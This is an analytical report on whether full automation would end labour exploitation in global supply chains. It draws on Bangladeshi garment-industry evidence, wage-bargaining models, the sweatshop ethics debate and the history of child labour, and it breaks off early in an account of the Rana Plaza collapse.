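# Would full automation end labour exploitation in global supply chains?

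## How buyers shape conditions in distant factories

Most of the clothes and electronics sold in rich countries come from factories that the companies selling them do not own. A brand or retailer, known as the buyer or lead firm, designs the product and orders it from a supplier, usually in a country with much lower wages. For decades unions, journalists and labour scholars have documented low pay, very long hours and dangerous buildings among these suppliers, and many of them hold the buyers responsible along with the factory owners. Some advocates of full automation, in which machines can do all the work of production, think it would end the problem because there would be no factory workers left to exploit. Critics reply that the workers would lose their jobs and get nothing better, and that the outcome would then depend on who owned the machines and who had a claim on their output.

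Both camps usually assume that buyers in rich countries impose conditions on workers they never meet. The best evidence for this comes from the clothing industry, particularly in Bangladesh, which has about four million garment workers and exports more clothing than any country except China.

### Who decides what

When a brand in Europe or the United States orders a cotton shirt, it chooses the design, the quantity and the date the shirt must reach shops. Its purchasing staff use these to set a price and a shipping date, then offer the order to competing factories. *Buyers' Sourcing Strategies and Suppliers' Markups in Bangladeshi Garments* (Cajal-Grossi, Macchiavello and Noguera, 2023) describes how this works in Bangladesh, where the buyer provides a design and technical specifications, and the factory buys the fabric, cuts it, sews it and packs the shirts. The price normally covers all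 costs up to the port. The supplier therefore pays for cloth and wages weeks before the buyer pays for the shirts.

If the factory has taken on more than it can sew, it may pass part of the order to a smaller workshop, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge. The sewing worker at the end of the chain is typically a young woman from the countryside, who repeats one operation on a collar or a cuff to meet an hourly target. Her employer sets the target, her hours and her pay, but has to work within the price, deadline and volume that the buyer has already set.

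A supplier can refuse the terms, but few do, because the supplier loses more than the buyer if the deal fails. *Squeezing workers' rights in global supply chains* (Anner, 2019) traces this imbalance to several changes since the mid-1990s. Between 1995 and 2004 governments phased out the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, the quota system that had governed the clothing trade. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and Vietnam in 2007, so more factories bid for the same orders. Meanwhile retailers merged, and bar codes and electronic ordering let the biggest run supply networks across many countries. One Bangladeshi supplier told Anner's surveyors that factories accept low prices "in fear of losing the order to someone else".

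### Where a supplier finds twenty cents

In an invented example, a shirt leaves the port at a price of 5.00 dollars. Fabric costs 3.00, overheads (rent, power, machines, managers, repairs) 1.10 and labour 0.60, leaving the supplier a margin of 0.30. The next season the buyer offers 4.80. The table shows what it would take for each line to absorb the whole 0.20 cut.

| Line | Before | After | What it would take |
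|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.30 | 0.10 | Profit per shirt falls by two thirds |
| Fabric | 3.00 | 2.80 | Cloth 7 per cent cheaper, still to the buyer's specification |
| Overheads | 1.10 | 0.90 | 22 per cent more shirts from the same building, or less spending on the building |
| Labour | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50 per cent more shirts for each paid hour |

When a buyer cuts the price it pays, the supplier can save little on fabric, because the buyer specifies it and world cotton prices drive its cost. Some of the cut will come out of the supplier's margin, and the rest has to come from labour and overheads.

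A legal minimum wage may stop the employer from cutting the hourly rate, but it does not limit the pace of work. Anner describes a worker whose target rises from 80 to 90 operations an hour. On the invented shirt, that cuts the labour cost from 60 cents to about 53, recovering seven of the twenty cents. The employer saves the same amount by leaving the pace alone and having her work 54 hours for 48 hours' pay. An employer can also combine faster work with unpaid overtime.

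Most overheads, by contrast, stay the same whether the lines run or stand idle. More orders spread the rent over more shirts, so the supplier has reason to accept every order it can get, including some that lose money. On the numbers above, any price over 3.60 covers fabric and wages and leaves something towards the rent, so the supplier is better off than it would be with the lines idle. This probably explains why, in an International Labour Organization (ILO) survey that Anner cites, 52 per cent of Bangladeshi suppliers said they had sold below cost.

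When a factory's order book is this full, its workers put in long hours to meet deadlines. Orders vary from month to month, and a factory that hired for its busiest month would pay idle workers in the others, so it hires for a quieter month and covers the peaks with overtime. If a buyer's new date leaves a line 25 working days to sew an order instead of 30, an eight-hour shift has to grow to 9.6 hours. If the buyer also changes the buttons after sewing has begun, the shift gets longer still. When even a 70-hour week is not enough, the supplier sends the surplus work to a subcontractor, often a smaller workplace that no safety inspector visits.

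Safety suffers for a similar reason. Anner draws on the economist Michael Piore's argument that a factory can shorten its hours when orders fall but cannot shrink its building, so owners who fear slow months rent cheap premises and crowd them. Stock then blocks the aisles and exits. Owners can also save money immediately by delaying wiring repairs, and the delay makes no visible difference to the shirts buyers receive.

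A supplier can also respond to price pressure by wasting less cloth (using 1 per cent less saves three cents here) or organising the line better, and a union or labour inspector can stop it from exploiting workers. Where unions and inspectors are weak, squeezing workers is the quickest response. According to Harvard Business School's *Predatory Purchasing Practices in Global Supply Chains*, a summary of Anner's later research on India, garment exporters there responded to price and deadline pressure in 2017 and 2018 with higher hourly quotas, more overtime, short contracts that avoided benefits, and outsourcing to unregistered factories. Some managers also abused workers verbally and physically to make them work faster.

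### What factories and workers in Bangladesh reported

Anner's Bangladesh study is the most direct evidence on purchasing practices, meaning buyers' prices, lead times, late order changes and payment terms. He and a local team surveyed 223 garment factories between March 2016 and March 2017, then interviewed 188 workers in their homes, away from their managers. Anner compared the results with American and European import records.

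The factories reported that their average price per garment fell from 5.03 dollars in 2011 to 4.64 in 2016, or nearly 8 per cent before inflation. For shirts, blouses and other tops, the price fell by 43 cents, from 5.01 to 4.58, which is more than twice the hypothetical cut of twenty cents. The average lead time, from order to shipment, fell from 93.4 days to 85.8, and buyers took about a fifth longer to pay. About 26 per cent of suppliers said buyers often changed specifications after production had started, and another 55 per cent said they sometimes did.

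Costs were rising over the same years. In December 2013 the government raised the minimum wage by 77 per cent, from 39 to 68 dollars a month, and 87 per cent of the suppliers said their buyers did not pay more afterwards. A 50 per cent rise in the wage bill would by itself wipe out the margin on the invented shirt.

Part of the fall in prices after 2011 reflects cheaper cloth, because cotton was exceptionally expensive that year after more than doubling in price over twelve months. Anner responds that between 2015 and 2017 cotton rose by 22 per cent while the price of Bangladeshi cotton trousers fell by 10 per cent. This is a fair reply for those two years, but the size of the squeeze since 2011 remains uncertain. Factory owners also had to report prices from five years before and had a motive to blame their customers, and firms that had already closed because of the squeeze could not answer.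 The findings on shorter lead times and slower payments share these reporting weaknesses, but they do not depend on the price of cotton.

In Anner's figures, the average profit margin was 7.69 per cent in 2016, after a fall of 13.3 per cent. If that fall is relative, the margin was about 8.9 per cent in 2011, and profit per garment fell from roughly 45 cents to 36. Owners would then have absorbed some nine cents of a 39-cent drop in price. The other 30 cents came from cheaper cloth, higher productivity and the workforce, in proportions that cannot be determined from the survey.

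The workers reported an average week of more than 63 hours, and 77 per cent said that overtime was obligatory. Women earned 77 dollars a month without overtime and 99 with overtime and bonuses. If the normal week is 48 hours, as in Bangladeshi law, the extra 22 dollars paid for about 66 hours of overtime a month. That is 33 cents an hour, less than the 37 cents the women earned in normal time. Overtime should pay more than normal time, so some of the hours probably went unpaid or underpaid, although averages from a small survey cannot prove it. Only 4 per cent of the women said that their wages always covered their living costs.

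Anner also links falling prices to violations of workers' rights. Using an index of 108 kinds of violation of the freedom to organise, bargain and strike, he shows that since 2000 the price of Bangladeshi trousers has tended to fall while violations have tended to rise. The two trends may have separate causes, and the Bangladeshi government's own hostility to unions is an obvious candidate. His comparison between countries is weaker still. The share of American clothing imports coming from the worst violators rose from 43 per cent in 2005 to 71 per cent in 2015, but China and Vietnam, which both have the maximum score of 10, account for 23 of those 28 percentage points. India and Indonesia improved their scores over the decade. Buyers did shift orders towards countries where workers cannot organise freely, which is a serious finding, but it does not show that low prices made those countries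 more repressive.

### What long-term buyers pay

Cajal-Grossi and colleagues complicate the picture so far of a nearly all-powerful buyer by distinguishing two kinds of buyer. Spot buyers spread short-term orders among many factories and take the lowest bid. Relational buyers give repeat orders to a few suppliers and expect reliability in return. Levi Strauss and J.C. Penney bought similar amounts of woven clothing in Bangladesh, but in a typical year Levi's used seven or eight factories and Penney about 26.

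Comparing the two approaches fairly requires data on costs, which Bangladeshi customs records help provide. Exporters who import cloth duty-free must declare which export order it is for. The three economists used records from 2005 to 2012 to match the price and quantity of fabric to each order, and added production and staff records from a sample of factories. They then compared orders that different buyers placed with the same factory for the same product in the same year.

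Relational buyers paid more. The fabric cost the same and similar workers took similar time to sew it, so the difference was mark-up, the gap between the price and the cost of making one more unit. The mark-up was about 11 per cent higher for a buyer like Gap, the most relational of the large buyers, than for the average buyer. On the invented shirt, where fabric and labour come to 3.60 and the mark-up is 1.40, that is about 15 cents, three quarters of the price cut.

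Their explanation is that suppliers have some power of their own. When a strike or a political shutdown halves a factory's capacity, the owner decides whose order to finish, and no court can effectively punish a late delivery. The owner fills the orders of buyers who have promised good prices and future orders, while spot buyers, who save money in normal times, go without. The American clothing group VF Corporation provides a test, since it changed from short-term contracts to lasting partnerships and extended the policy worldwide in 2010. The mark-ups that its Bangladeshi suppliers earned on its orders then rose relative to those on other buyers' orders. VF's share of its suppliers' exports also rose, from 27 or 28 per cent to between 44 and 47, so these factories became more dependent on VF while earning more from it.

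The market is also less concentrated than talk of buyer power suggests. H&M, the largest buyer of woven garments in Bangladesh, had 5.2 per cent of the trade. This does not refute Anner, because leverage depends on what each side loses when a deal fails. H&M bought from about 60 factories a year, while the median exporter in the sample sold to five buyers. If that exporter's sales were evenly split among its buyers, losing H&M would cut its business by a fifth, while H&M would lose one of about 60 suppliers in Bangladesh.

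Workers who sewed mainly for relational buyers earned no more than colleagues in the same factory who sewed for spot buyers, and neither wages nor overtime changed with the share of a factory's output that went to relational buyers. The finding is not conclusive, because a benefit that a factory spread slowly over its whole workforce would be hard to detect this way. Still, it suggests that owners keep the gains from a better price unless something obliges them to share. Owners have leverage over workers, just as buyers do over owners, and that leverage remains when buyers ease their pressure.

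### Poor conditions, exploitation and forced labour

Poor conditions and exploitation are different things, and the difference matters for the argument about automation, though writers on supply chains often run them together. Poor conditions, such as heat, noise, low pay and long hours, can exist where nobody takes advantage of anyone, as when a family works itself to exhaustion on its own land. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, and it can happen even when the worker gains from the deal. A woman who earns 99 dollars a month sewing, and would earn 50 in her village, is better off for the job. She may still be exploited if her employer or his customers could easily pay more but do not because she has nowhere better to go.

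Forced labour is narrower. RESPECT's *Global Facts and Figures on Forced Labour* (2022) gives the ILO's definition as work that a person has not offered to do voluntarily and that someone exacts under threat of a penalty. Practical signs include debts the worker cannot clear, restricted movement and withheld wages. Poverty alone does not meet the test. The "obligatory" overtime in Anner's survey is a borderline case. It is probably not forced labour if the worker can quit and collect what she has earned, but it may well be if her employer holds back last month's pay until she does the extra hours.

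The latest official estimate, published in 2022 by the ILO, Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration, is that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. Researchers were still using this figure in 2026, including Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues in *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment*. The UN Global Compact, the UN's business initiative, reports that private employers exploit 17.3 million people outside the sex trade. States impose forced labour on another 3.9 million, which leaves about 6.4 million in forced commercial sexual exploitation. More than half of all forced labour is in upper-middle-income or high-income countries, according to Global Issues' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022).

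Nobody knows with much confidence how much forced labour is in export supply chains. Walk Free's *Importing Risk* (2023) puts nearly two thirds of it in global supply chains. The 17.3 million people in private forced labour outside the sex trade are 63 per cent of the total, so the claim appears to count all of them, including those on building sites and farms that serve only local customers. If so, two thirds is far too high an estimate of the share that foreign buyers influence.

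The ILO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and two UN agencies made an earlier attempt in 2019. Their report, *Ending child labour, forced labour and human trafficking in global supply chains*, uses trade tables to estimate how much labour goes into exports, but it describes its forced-labour results as experimental. Its firmer numbers concern child labour. According to a summary by BMAS, the German labour ministry, 26 per cent of child labour in eastern and south-eastern Asia goes into goods that other regions buy, either as finished exports or as inputs to them. The share in sub-Saharan Africa is 12 per cent. Applying those shares to the 17.3 million would give between 2 and 4.5 million people whose work feeds exports. The range is crude because forced adults and working children do different jobs in different places, and it leaves out state-imposed labour,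 some of which also feeds exports. It does suggest that most forced labour serves domestic customers, so automating export factories or reforming their buyers would not affect it directly.

Even within export chains, forced labour tends to occur far from the buyer's own contracts. *Supply Chain Due Diligence Risk Assessment for the EU* (Hurt, Ledebur and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical model of 30 million European firms and their 900 million supply links to count how many steps separate each firm from a foreign industry with a record of child or forced labour. About 8.5 per cent of firms had such an industry among their direct suppliers, 82 per cent among their suppliers' suppliers, and 99 per cent one step further back. These figures are upper bounds of a sort, because the model identifies risky industries and not proven abuse. A clothing brand bargains with the factory that sews its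 shirts, but the cotton may come from a farm three or four contracts away. The price the brand pays still limits what everyone further back can earn.

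## The argument that full automation would end exploitation

Most attempts to help factory workers try to change how buyers order or how employers behave. Advocates of full automation would instead take workers out of the factory. None of the best-known advocates has made the full argument for global supply chains. Its parts come from a magazine reporter, a start-up, a libertarian columnist, a law lecturer and a communist, most of whom were discussing other workers.

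### Who argues what

The closest match to this argument is Vice's 2017 essay *The Case for Letting Robots Make Our Clothes*. Its reporter visited garment factories in Hyderabad, in southern India, that sew for brands such as Zara and Banana Republic. One of them, Chermas, had 800 workers, most of whom earned between 4,000 and 10,000 rupees a month (about 61 to 154 dollars). The factory was clean, and Subash, a 46-year-old sample maker, thought his job was a relatively good one for his community. The reporter still found the work monotonous and exhausting, and also cited abuses that garment workers had described to Human Rights Watch, including forced overtime and physical abuse. The reporter suggests that robots are a "possible solution".

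That suggestion comes with conditions. Leila Janah, who ran a company that finds digital work for poor communities, told the reporter that firms without human workers should pay higher taxes to fund safety nets, retraining and a universal basic income. David Bourne, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted small local workshops in which robots do the larger cutting and stitching and people do the fine detail. The essay is therefore a case for partial automation with a good deal of public spending, and its author admits that millions of people could lose their jobs.

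Christian Britschgi makes a similar argument about American warehouses in *Bernie Sanders Thinks Amazon Warehouse Jobs Are Exploitative* (Reason, October 2025). Senator Sanders had attacked Amazon over reports that it planned to automate up to 75 per cent of the jobs in its fulfilment centres. In 2018 he had campaigned against conditions there, which some workers compared to those in a sweatshop. Britschgi replies that anyone who thinks the jobs are that bad should be happy for robots to take them. He expects a more productive economy to offer the workers less strenuous work, as it did for Americans who once worked on farms and in shoe factories. The shoe factories are an awkward example, since much of that work moved to Asia and is now part of the global supply chains this report covers.

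The boldest version of this argument comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive. They think most people would be far richer anyway, because people can also get income from dividends, rent and state benefits. They cite Qatar's citizens, who live well on the work of migrants, as an example of what this future could look like, and the decline of child labour as a precedent.

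John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, objects to work itself. In The Philosophers' Magazine, his *The Case Against Work* argues that employers dominate their staff, that outsourcing has made jobs insecure, and that work takes over people's minds even at home. The first two complaints fit a garment worker well. An employer who can take away her livelihood has power over her even if he never uses it, and the freedom to quit means little when every other job is as bad. Danaher also describes "fissuring", in which companies contract out everything except their core business and pay less for it, as clothing brands did with sewing. However, he limits his thesis to developed countries, and his definition of work leaves out slavery and subsistence farming. He welcomes automation if redistribution comes with it, and *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) urges people to hasten it.

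Aaron Bastani, co-founder of the British left-wing outlet Novara Media, called for "full automation of everything and common ownership of that which is automated" in a podcast reported by P2P Foundation (2016). In *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist* (2020), he follows Marx in arguing that replacing workers with machines causes huge suffering and exploitation under capitalism and becomes an opportunity only under a different system. In an interview for Exeposé's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he also counts "what automation does to development" among the crises ahead, and so addresses workers in poor countries more directly than Britschgi or Mechanize do. His critics doubt that he has a route to common ownership. The sociologist Featherstone, in *Aaron Bastani, 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'*, asks why elites who profit from scarcity would share the new abundance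 when the law lets them restrict it. Featherstone also thinks Bastani's claim that the outcome depends on political will fits poorly with the rest of his book, where he presents technology as the main driver of change.

Only the Vice essay is about supply chains. The other authors write about work in general or about rich countries, and their optimism depends on that focus. Britschgi assumes an economy with better jobs to move to, Danaher assumes a state that can redistribute, and Barnett and colleagues are confident only about "citizens of high-income democracies". Applying their conclusions to Dhaka or Hyderabad would require separate evidence that these conditions exist there.

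Others disagree that bad jobs are best given to machines. Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, agree that robots should clear minefields and toxic waste, but argue that many jobs engineers call dirty or dull are bad because of how employers treat the people who do them. Sewing supports their view. Subash hoped that if he ever left Chermas he would open a tailoring shop, where he would presumably do much the same work on his own terms. If conditions make a job bad, an employer can improve them and keep the worker. Advocates of automation can answer that employers have had decades to do so. The Vice essay makes largely the same point about fair-trade brands, which have stayed small.

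### The argument in four premises

Put together, the advocates' case runs as follows:

1. Buyers can impose low pay and dangerous conditions on distant workers because they need cheap labour.
2. Full automation removes that need.
3. Buyers then have no workers to press, so their leverage over workers ends and the abuse ends with it.
4. The people who used to do the work live on something other than wages.

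The first three premises imply only that nobody would exploit factory workers in supply chains. This is nearly true by definition, because a fully automated factory has no workers to exploit. Most people who care about the question want to know whether the workers who lost their jobs would be better off, and that depends on premise 4.

Premise 1 contains a mistake that affects the rest of the argument. Leverage comes from having less to lose, so the buyer's need for labour weakens the buyer's position. That need gives workers and suppliers what little leverage they have, as when relational buyers paid Bangladeshi factories extra for reliability. The buyer and the factory owner have power over the worker because she needs the wage. Full automation would remove the buyer's need for her labour, but she would still need an income.

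Premise 2 is partly an engineering question. The chief executive of SoftWear, an American maker of sewing robots, wanted to make clothes anywhere and "not rely on cheap labor and outsourcing", according to Robohub's *Sewing a mechanical future*. The Vice reporter found that his machines could not handle frills or layers of lace. But the argument concerns a world where machines can do everything, so the premise can stand for now. The bargaining model below covers the long period in which machines can do only some of the work.

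Premise 3 holds only in the factory. If machines could do all production, nobody would gain by underpaying workers to make things. But a woman who has lost her job and has no savings is in a weaker position than before, and a moneylender or landlord can take advantage of that as easily as an employer can. Others could still profit from her poverty through the sex trade.

On the economics, premise 4 is the hardest to meet through earnings. Barnett, who also wrote for Mechanize, had already explained why. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) starts from a standard formula for output, Y = A × L^a × K^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as buildings and roads, and A is the state of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Since a is less than one, more labour means a lower wage unless capital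 or technology grows too. If a is 0.6, machines that can do any human job multiply the effective workforce by ten, and nothing else changes, the wage falls by about 60 per cent.

In practice capital and technology would grow as well, partly because the machines would help to build and invent things, so Barnett thinks wages might rise for many years after such machines arrive. In the long run he expects limits on land, energy and invention to push wages down. If labour and capital both grow tenfold on a fixed amount of land, and b is 0.3, the wage still falls by about a fifth. He puts the chance that wages drop below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. When only humans worked, starvation put a floor under wages by shrinking the workforce. Machines remove that floor because they can keep working for the cost of their energy.

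*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) uses a different model but reaches a similar pair of possible outcomes. Wages grow as long as investment in capital stays far enough ahead of automation. If automation outpaces investment, wages eventually collapse. Both models treat the economy as a single unit, so even their good outcomes do not show whether a country that mainly exports clothing would share in the investment.

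### How a machine changes a wage before it replaces anyone

Economists often treat pay as the division of a surplus. A worker will not accept less than her outside option, the best she could do if the deal ended. Her employer will not pay more than her work is worth to him. Bargaining settles how much of the gap each side gets:

wage = outside option + share × (value of the work − outside option)

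In an invented example, a woman could earn 90 dollars a month in her village, and her sewing is worth 300 dollars a month to a factory owner after his other costs. The gap is 210 dollars. Because she is one of many applicants and has no union, she gets only a fifth of it, or 42 dollars. Her monthly wage is therefore 132 dollars, and the owner keeps 168.

Then somebody offers the owner a machine that does the same work for 200 dollars a month, including repairs and power. He now has no reason to pay her more than 200, so 200 replaces 300 in the formula and her wage falls to 112, even if he never buys the machine. She sews the same shirts and they sell for the same price, but 20 dollars a month moves from her to him, or to the buyer if the buyer knows about the machine and asks for a lower price.

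| Situation | Outside option | Most the owner would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 90 | 300 | Wage of 132 |
| Machine costs 200 | 90 | 200 | Wage of 112 |
| Machine costs 100 | 90 | 100 | Wage of 92 |
| Machine costs 80 | 90 | 80 | Job ends; she has 90 |
| Machine costs 80, village crowded with laid-off workers | 70 | 80 | Wage of 72 |

A cheaper machine weakens workers before it replaces them. Each ten-dollar drop in its cost lowers the worker's wage by two dollars. By the time the machine costs the same as her outside option, she still has the job but is no better off than she would be in the village.

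In the last row, many factories shut their sewing lines at once, and the women they lay off compete for the same village work, pushing its pay down to 70. A person willing to work for 72 is cheaper than a machine at 80, so some factories would go back to hiring, at little more than half the original wage. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds the same tendency in a model of a whole economy. Displaced workers push wages down, lower wages make further automation less worthwhile, and those who keep their jobs end up earning little more than the cost of the machines that could replace them. The paper argues that firms automate too much because each ignores the spending that workers' lost wages would have supported, but its wage result also matters for exploitation, because a period of cheap machines and poor workers could be worse than the present for the people still employed.

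There is evidence from the United States that the threat of automation alone lowers pay. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, compared an index of how easily machines could do each job with wages in the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. He concludes that workers earned less because their jobs were easier to automate, even where firms had not adopted the technology. The effect was stronger where unions were stronger. The formula predicts this, because workers who win a larger share have more to lose. With a share of 0.5, the woman's wage would start at 195, and the machine at 200 would cut it by 50 dollars instead of 20.

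Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power*, also argue that the threat of automation weakens workers in wage talks, and use it to explain why American pay varies so little when unemployment rises and falls. Their evidence is a model that fits the data, which is weaker support than Arnoud's comparison of jobs. Neither study covers a country like Bangladesh. A worker there who gets a very small share of a small gap has less to lose to automation, so the effect on pay might be modest, and employers might use the threat to demand longer hours or a faster pace.

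The simple formula leaves out some things that would help her. If the machine costs 200, a legal minimum wage of 120 would hold her pay at 120, and she would still cost the owner less than the machine. Once the machine costs less than 120, the same law would hasten her dismissal. Partial automation can also make a worker more valuable. If a better sewing machine raised the value of her work from 300 to 400, her wage would rise from 132 to 152. Britschgi expects robots to raise warehouse pay in this way, and the same effect is why machines have mostly raised wages over the past two centuries. It only works if some part of the job still needs her.

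Premise 4 also fits into the formula. Suppose her government paid 150 a month to anyone out of work. Her outside option would rise from 90 to 150 and her wage, with no machine, from 132 to 180. If a machine costing 80 then took the job, she would have 150, which is more than the 132 she first earned in the factory. An unconditional income that she kept while working would leave the gap between working and not working unchanged, because she would receive it either way, but it would let her hold out for longer, which ought to raise her share. In both cases the gain that advocates credit to the machine comes from the income, and she would benefit from that income with or without a machine. Automation could make such an income easier to afford, provided that the government paying it can tax whoever owns the machines.

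### Whether a deal that helps both sides can wrong one of them

In the model, the factory job makes the woman 42 dollars a month better off. She may still have a complaint, since the owner could pay her 195 and keep 105. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a complaint makes sense, and their answers affect what it would mean to end the exploitation by ending the job.

The best-known defence of sweatshops is by the American philosopher Matt Zwolinski. In *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), he argues that most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, even if only from a few bad options. The choice is strong evidence that they prefer the job to the alternatives, so taking it away will probably harm them. It is also autonomous enough to deserve respect in its own right, since people take these jobs to survive or to educate their children. He concludes that, other things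 being equal, it is wrong for outsiders to remove the option through import bans, boycotts, or laws that raise the cost of labour until the job disappears. He does not object to someone opening a better factory nearby and competing for the workers.

Zwolinski does not claim that the employer behaves well, or even permissibly. He also accepts that a deal can be exploitative while helping both sides, and gives an example from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. The master of a tugboat offered a ship in distress a rope for 1,000 pounds. The ship's master agreed, then sued and got 800 pounds back. The court found the price unjust even though the rescue left the ship far better off than no rescue.

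His main doubt is whether such a wrong can be worse than doing nothing. He reports that in 1996, workers at Nike's plant in Serang, Indonesia, earned 5,200 rupiahs a day, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Few people blame Nike for ignoring the farm workers, or an American firm that manufactures at home for doing nothing for Indonesians. It seems strange to condemn the one company that raised some poor people's incomes. The idea behind this is what Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim, that if a deal is voluntary, helps both sides and harms nobody else, making it cannot be morally worse than making no deal.

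Kates (2022) introduces the puzzle in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* with a case that bears directly on automation. In the example, two American electronics firms sell similar products, but Apple uses sweatshops in China and Mapple uses highly automated factories in California. The public condemns Apple and praises Mapple, although Apple has done more for Chinese workers.

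Michael Kates thinks that defenders of the nonworseness claim wrongly treat wages as gifts. If A bakes a cake alone and offers B a slice, B cannot complain that the slice is small. But if A provides the oven and flour, B provides the skill, and they bake the cake together, it belongs to both of them. A's oven was necessary, but so was B's skill, so A has no right to decide alone how much B gets. Kates thinks a sweatshop owner and his workers likewise produce something together. Nobody had to enter the arrangement, but once they have, each has a claim to a share in proportion to what they contributed. Kates does not say how large the workers' share should be.

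In his view, the workers' consent does not cancel the claim, because they cannot hold out for more without starving. One worker cannot waive it either, since accepting less weakens everyone else who is holding out for a fair wage. A cheap machine puts the same pressure on the other workers, even though nobody has agreed to anything.

A defender of Zwolinski might reply that Kates's principle does nothing for the farm worker on 2,000 rupiahs. Kates accepts this, because the farm worker did not help make the shoes and so has no claim on the proceeds, though she may have other claims as a citizen or a human being.

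Later writers have tried to accept part of each side's argument. David Faraci argues in *The Ethics of Sweatshops and the Dangers of Theoretical Oversimplification* (Cambridge University Press, 2019) that an employer may act wrongly by paying too little, yet outsiders may still be right not to stop him, because their options differ from his. He can raise the wage, while they may only be able to close the factory. Richard, in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, replies that this does not refute the defence of low wages, because its supporters also rely on Wertheimer's idea that a fair price is the one a properly competitive market would produce. On that view, a low wage in a crowded labour market may be fair. Kates regards this as a reason to reject the market standard, since even a perfect market would pay very little where millions of people want the same jobs.

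A writer for the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians draws a different lesson from the puzzle, suggesting that exploiting people may be as bad as it seems and that neglecting them may be worse than most of us assume. This is uncomfortable for advocates of automation, because a firm that replaces its workers with machines goes from exploiting them to neglecting them.

On nearly all these accounts, automating the factory ends the wrong of exploitation by ending the worker's claim. She no longer helps to make the shirts, so on Kates's principle she has no share in them as a producer. In the model, if half the gap is her fair share, exploitation costs her 63 dollars a month, the difference between 195 and 132. Replacing her with a machine does not give her the 63 dollars, and it takes away the 42 dollars of her share that she does receive. One could stretch Kates's principle to give workers whose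 underpaid labour financed the machines a claim on what the machines produce, but he does not argue this, and the claim would be hard to quantify.

Zwolinski's argument also shows that the case for automation is much stronger for forced labour than for ordinary low-paid factory work, although the Vice essay mostly describes the latter. The argument assumes that workers choose their jobs. People in forced labour have not chosen theirs, so their presence at work is no evidence that they prefer it, and a machine that removes their captors' reason to hold them may free them.

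### Whether machines ended child labour

Barnett and colleagues support their argument with child labour, a good example of people who stopped working and were better off. In their account, families in farming societies sent children to work because they could not afford not to. During the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, reapers, power looms and assembly lines made food and goods cheap. Families that no longer depended on their children's earnings stopped sending them to work, and mass schooling and legal bans followed. Barnett and colleagues expect future societies to see adult work in the same way, as unnecessary and perhaps inhumane.

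Machines in early factories created demand for child workers instead of reducing it. Spinning machines replaced the strength and skill of adults with tasks that a child could do, such as tying broken threads, and mill owners hired children in large numbers. Samuel Slater's cotton mill in Rhode Island, which began spinning in 1790, started with a workforce of children, some only about seven years old. In Britain, parish officials sent orphans to the mills as apprentices, who were bound to stay until adulthood and could not leave for other work. Parliament barred children under nine from most textile mills in 1833 and appointed inspectors to enforce the ban, decades before Britain had universal schooling.

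Glass bottles fit the Mechanize account better. In the nineteenth century, skilled glassblowers worked in teams with boys who held the moulds and carried hot bottles to the cooling ovens, often at night. Michael Owens, an American who had started work in a glass factory at about ten, built a machine in the early 1900s that gathered the glass and blew the bottle automatically. It eliminated the boys' tasks as well as the blowers'. Histories of the industry often repeat a 1913 verdict attributed to the National Child Labor Committee, which campaigned for legislation, that the machine had done more than the laws to get children out of glassworks. But a boy who no longer worked in a glassworks did not necessarily go to school. If his family still needed the money, he could look for work in a mine, in a mill or on the street.

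Economists who have tried to separate the causes of the decline in child labour attribute much of it to rising family income. Eric Edmonds studied Vietnam in the 1990s, when child labour fell steeply as the country grew richer. In a 2005 paper, he found that higher spending could account for about 80 per cent of the decline among households that climbed out of poverty. Much of Vietnam's growth in those years came from opening up farming and trade, and automation played little part. Laws seem to have mattered less than reformers hoped, at least at first. Carolyn Moehling compared American states with and without minimum working ages around 1900 and found that the limits contributed little to the decline. Adriana Lleras-Muney found that laws on work permits and school attendance did keep children in education longer between 1915 and 1939, though only modestly. Such laws may work best once most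 families can afford to obey them.

This supports Barnett and colleagues' main point, that children left work largely because their families could manage without their pay. But most of the money that made this possible was their parents' wages, which rose because machines made adult workers more productive. By the company's own account, full automation would make adult wages collapse, which would remove the income that released children from work. Children also had families who were obliged to feed them, so when a boy lost his place in a glassworks, the loss was bearable if his father had work.

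An adult garment worker's wages often support her family. Nobody would support her as the boy's parents supported him, unless a state or an owner of machines did so. Barnett and colleagues expect states to do it, and point out that public social spending in developed countries has grown from single digits to between 15 and 35 per cent of national income over the past century. Those payments go mainly to a country's own residents, and the woman who sews for a German retailer does not live in Germany. Garment workers have also lost their jobs before any other income arrived, when Bangladeshi factories dismissed thousands of children in 1993.

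## Bangladesh's garment factories since the Rana Plaza collapse

Since 2013, buyers have used their leverage to make Bangladesh's garment factories safer, and factory owners have installed machines that do some of the work. Bangladesh is therefore a good test of whether measures other than automation have helped garment workers. The belief that they have not is part of automation's appeal.

### Why workers entered a cracked building

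Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building in Savar, near Dhaka. Its owner, Sohel Rana, had a permit for commercial use but altered it illegally to hold factories. According to Odhikar (2013), a Bangladeshi human rights group that investigated the collapse, he kept adding floors after a member of parliament opened the building in 2009. By 2013 he had stacked steel rods, bricks and cement on top to build another floor. Five garment factories in the building employed almost 5,000 people.

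On 23 April 2013 large cracks appeared in the Rana Plaza building. The shops and the bank on the lower floors closed at once, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Rana Plaza*, but managers ordered the garment workers back the next day. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that a police director said the factories had ignored police instructions, and that the president of the exporters' association said they had also ignored its request to suspend work.

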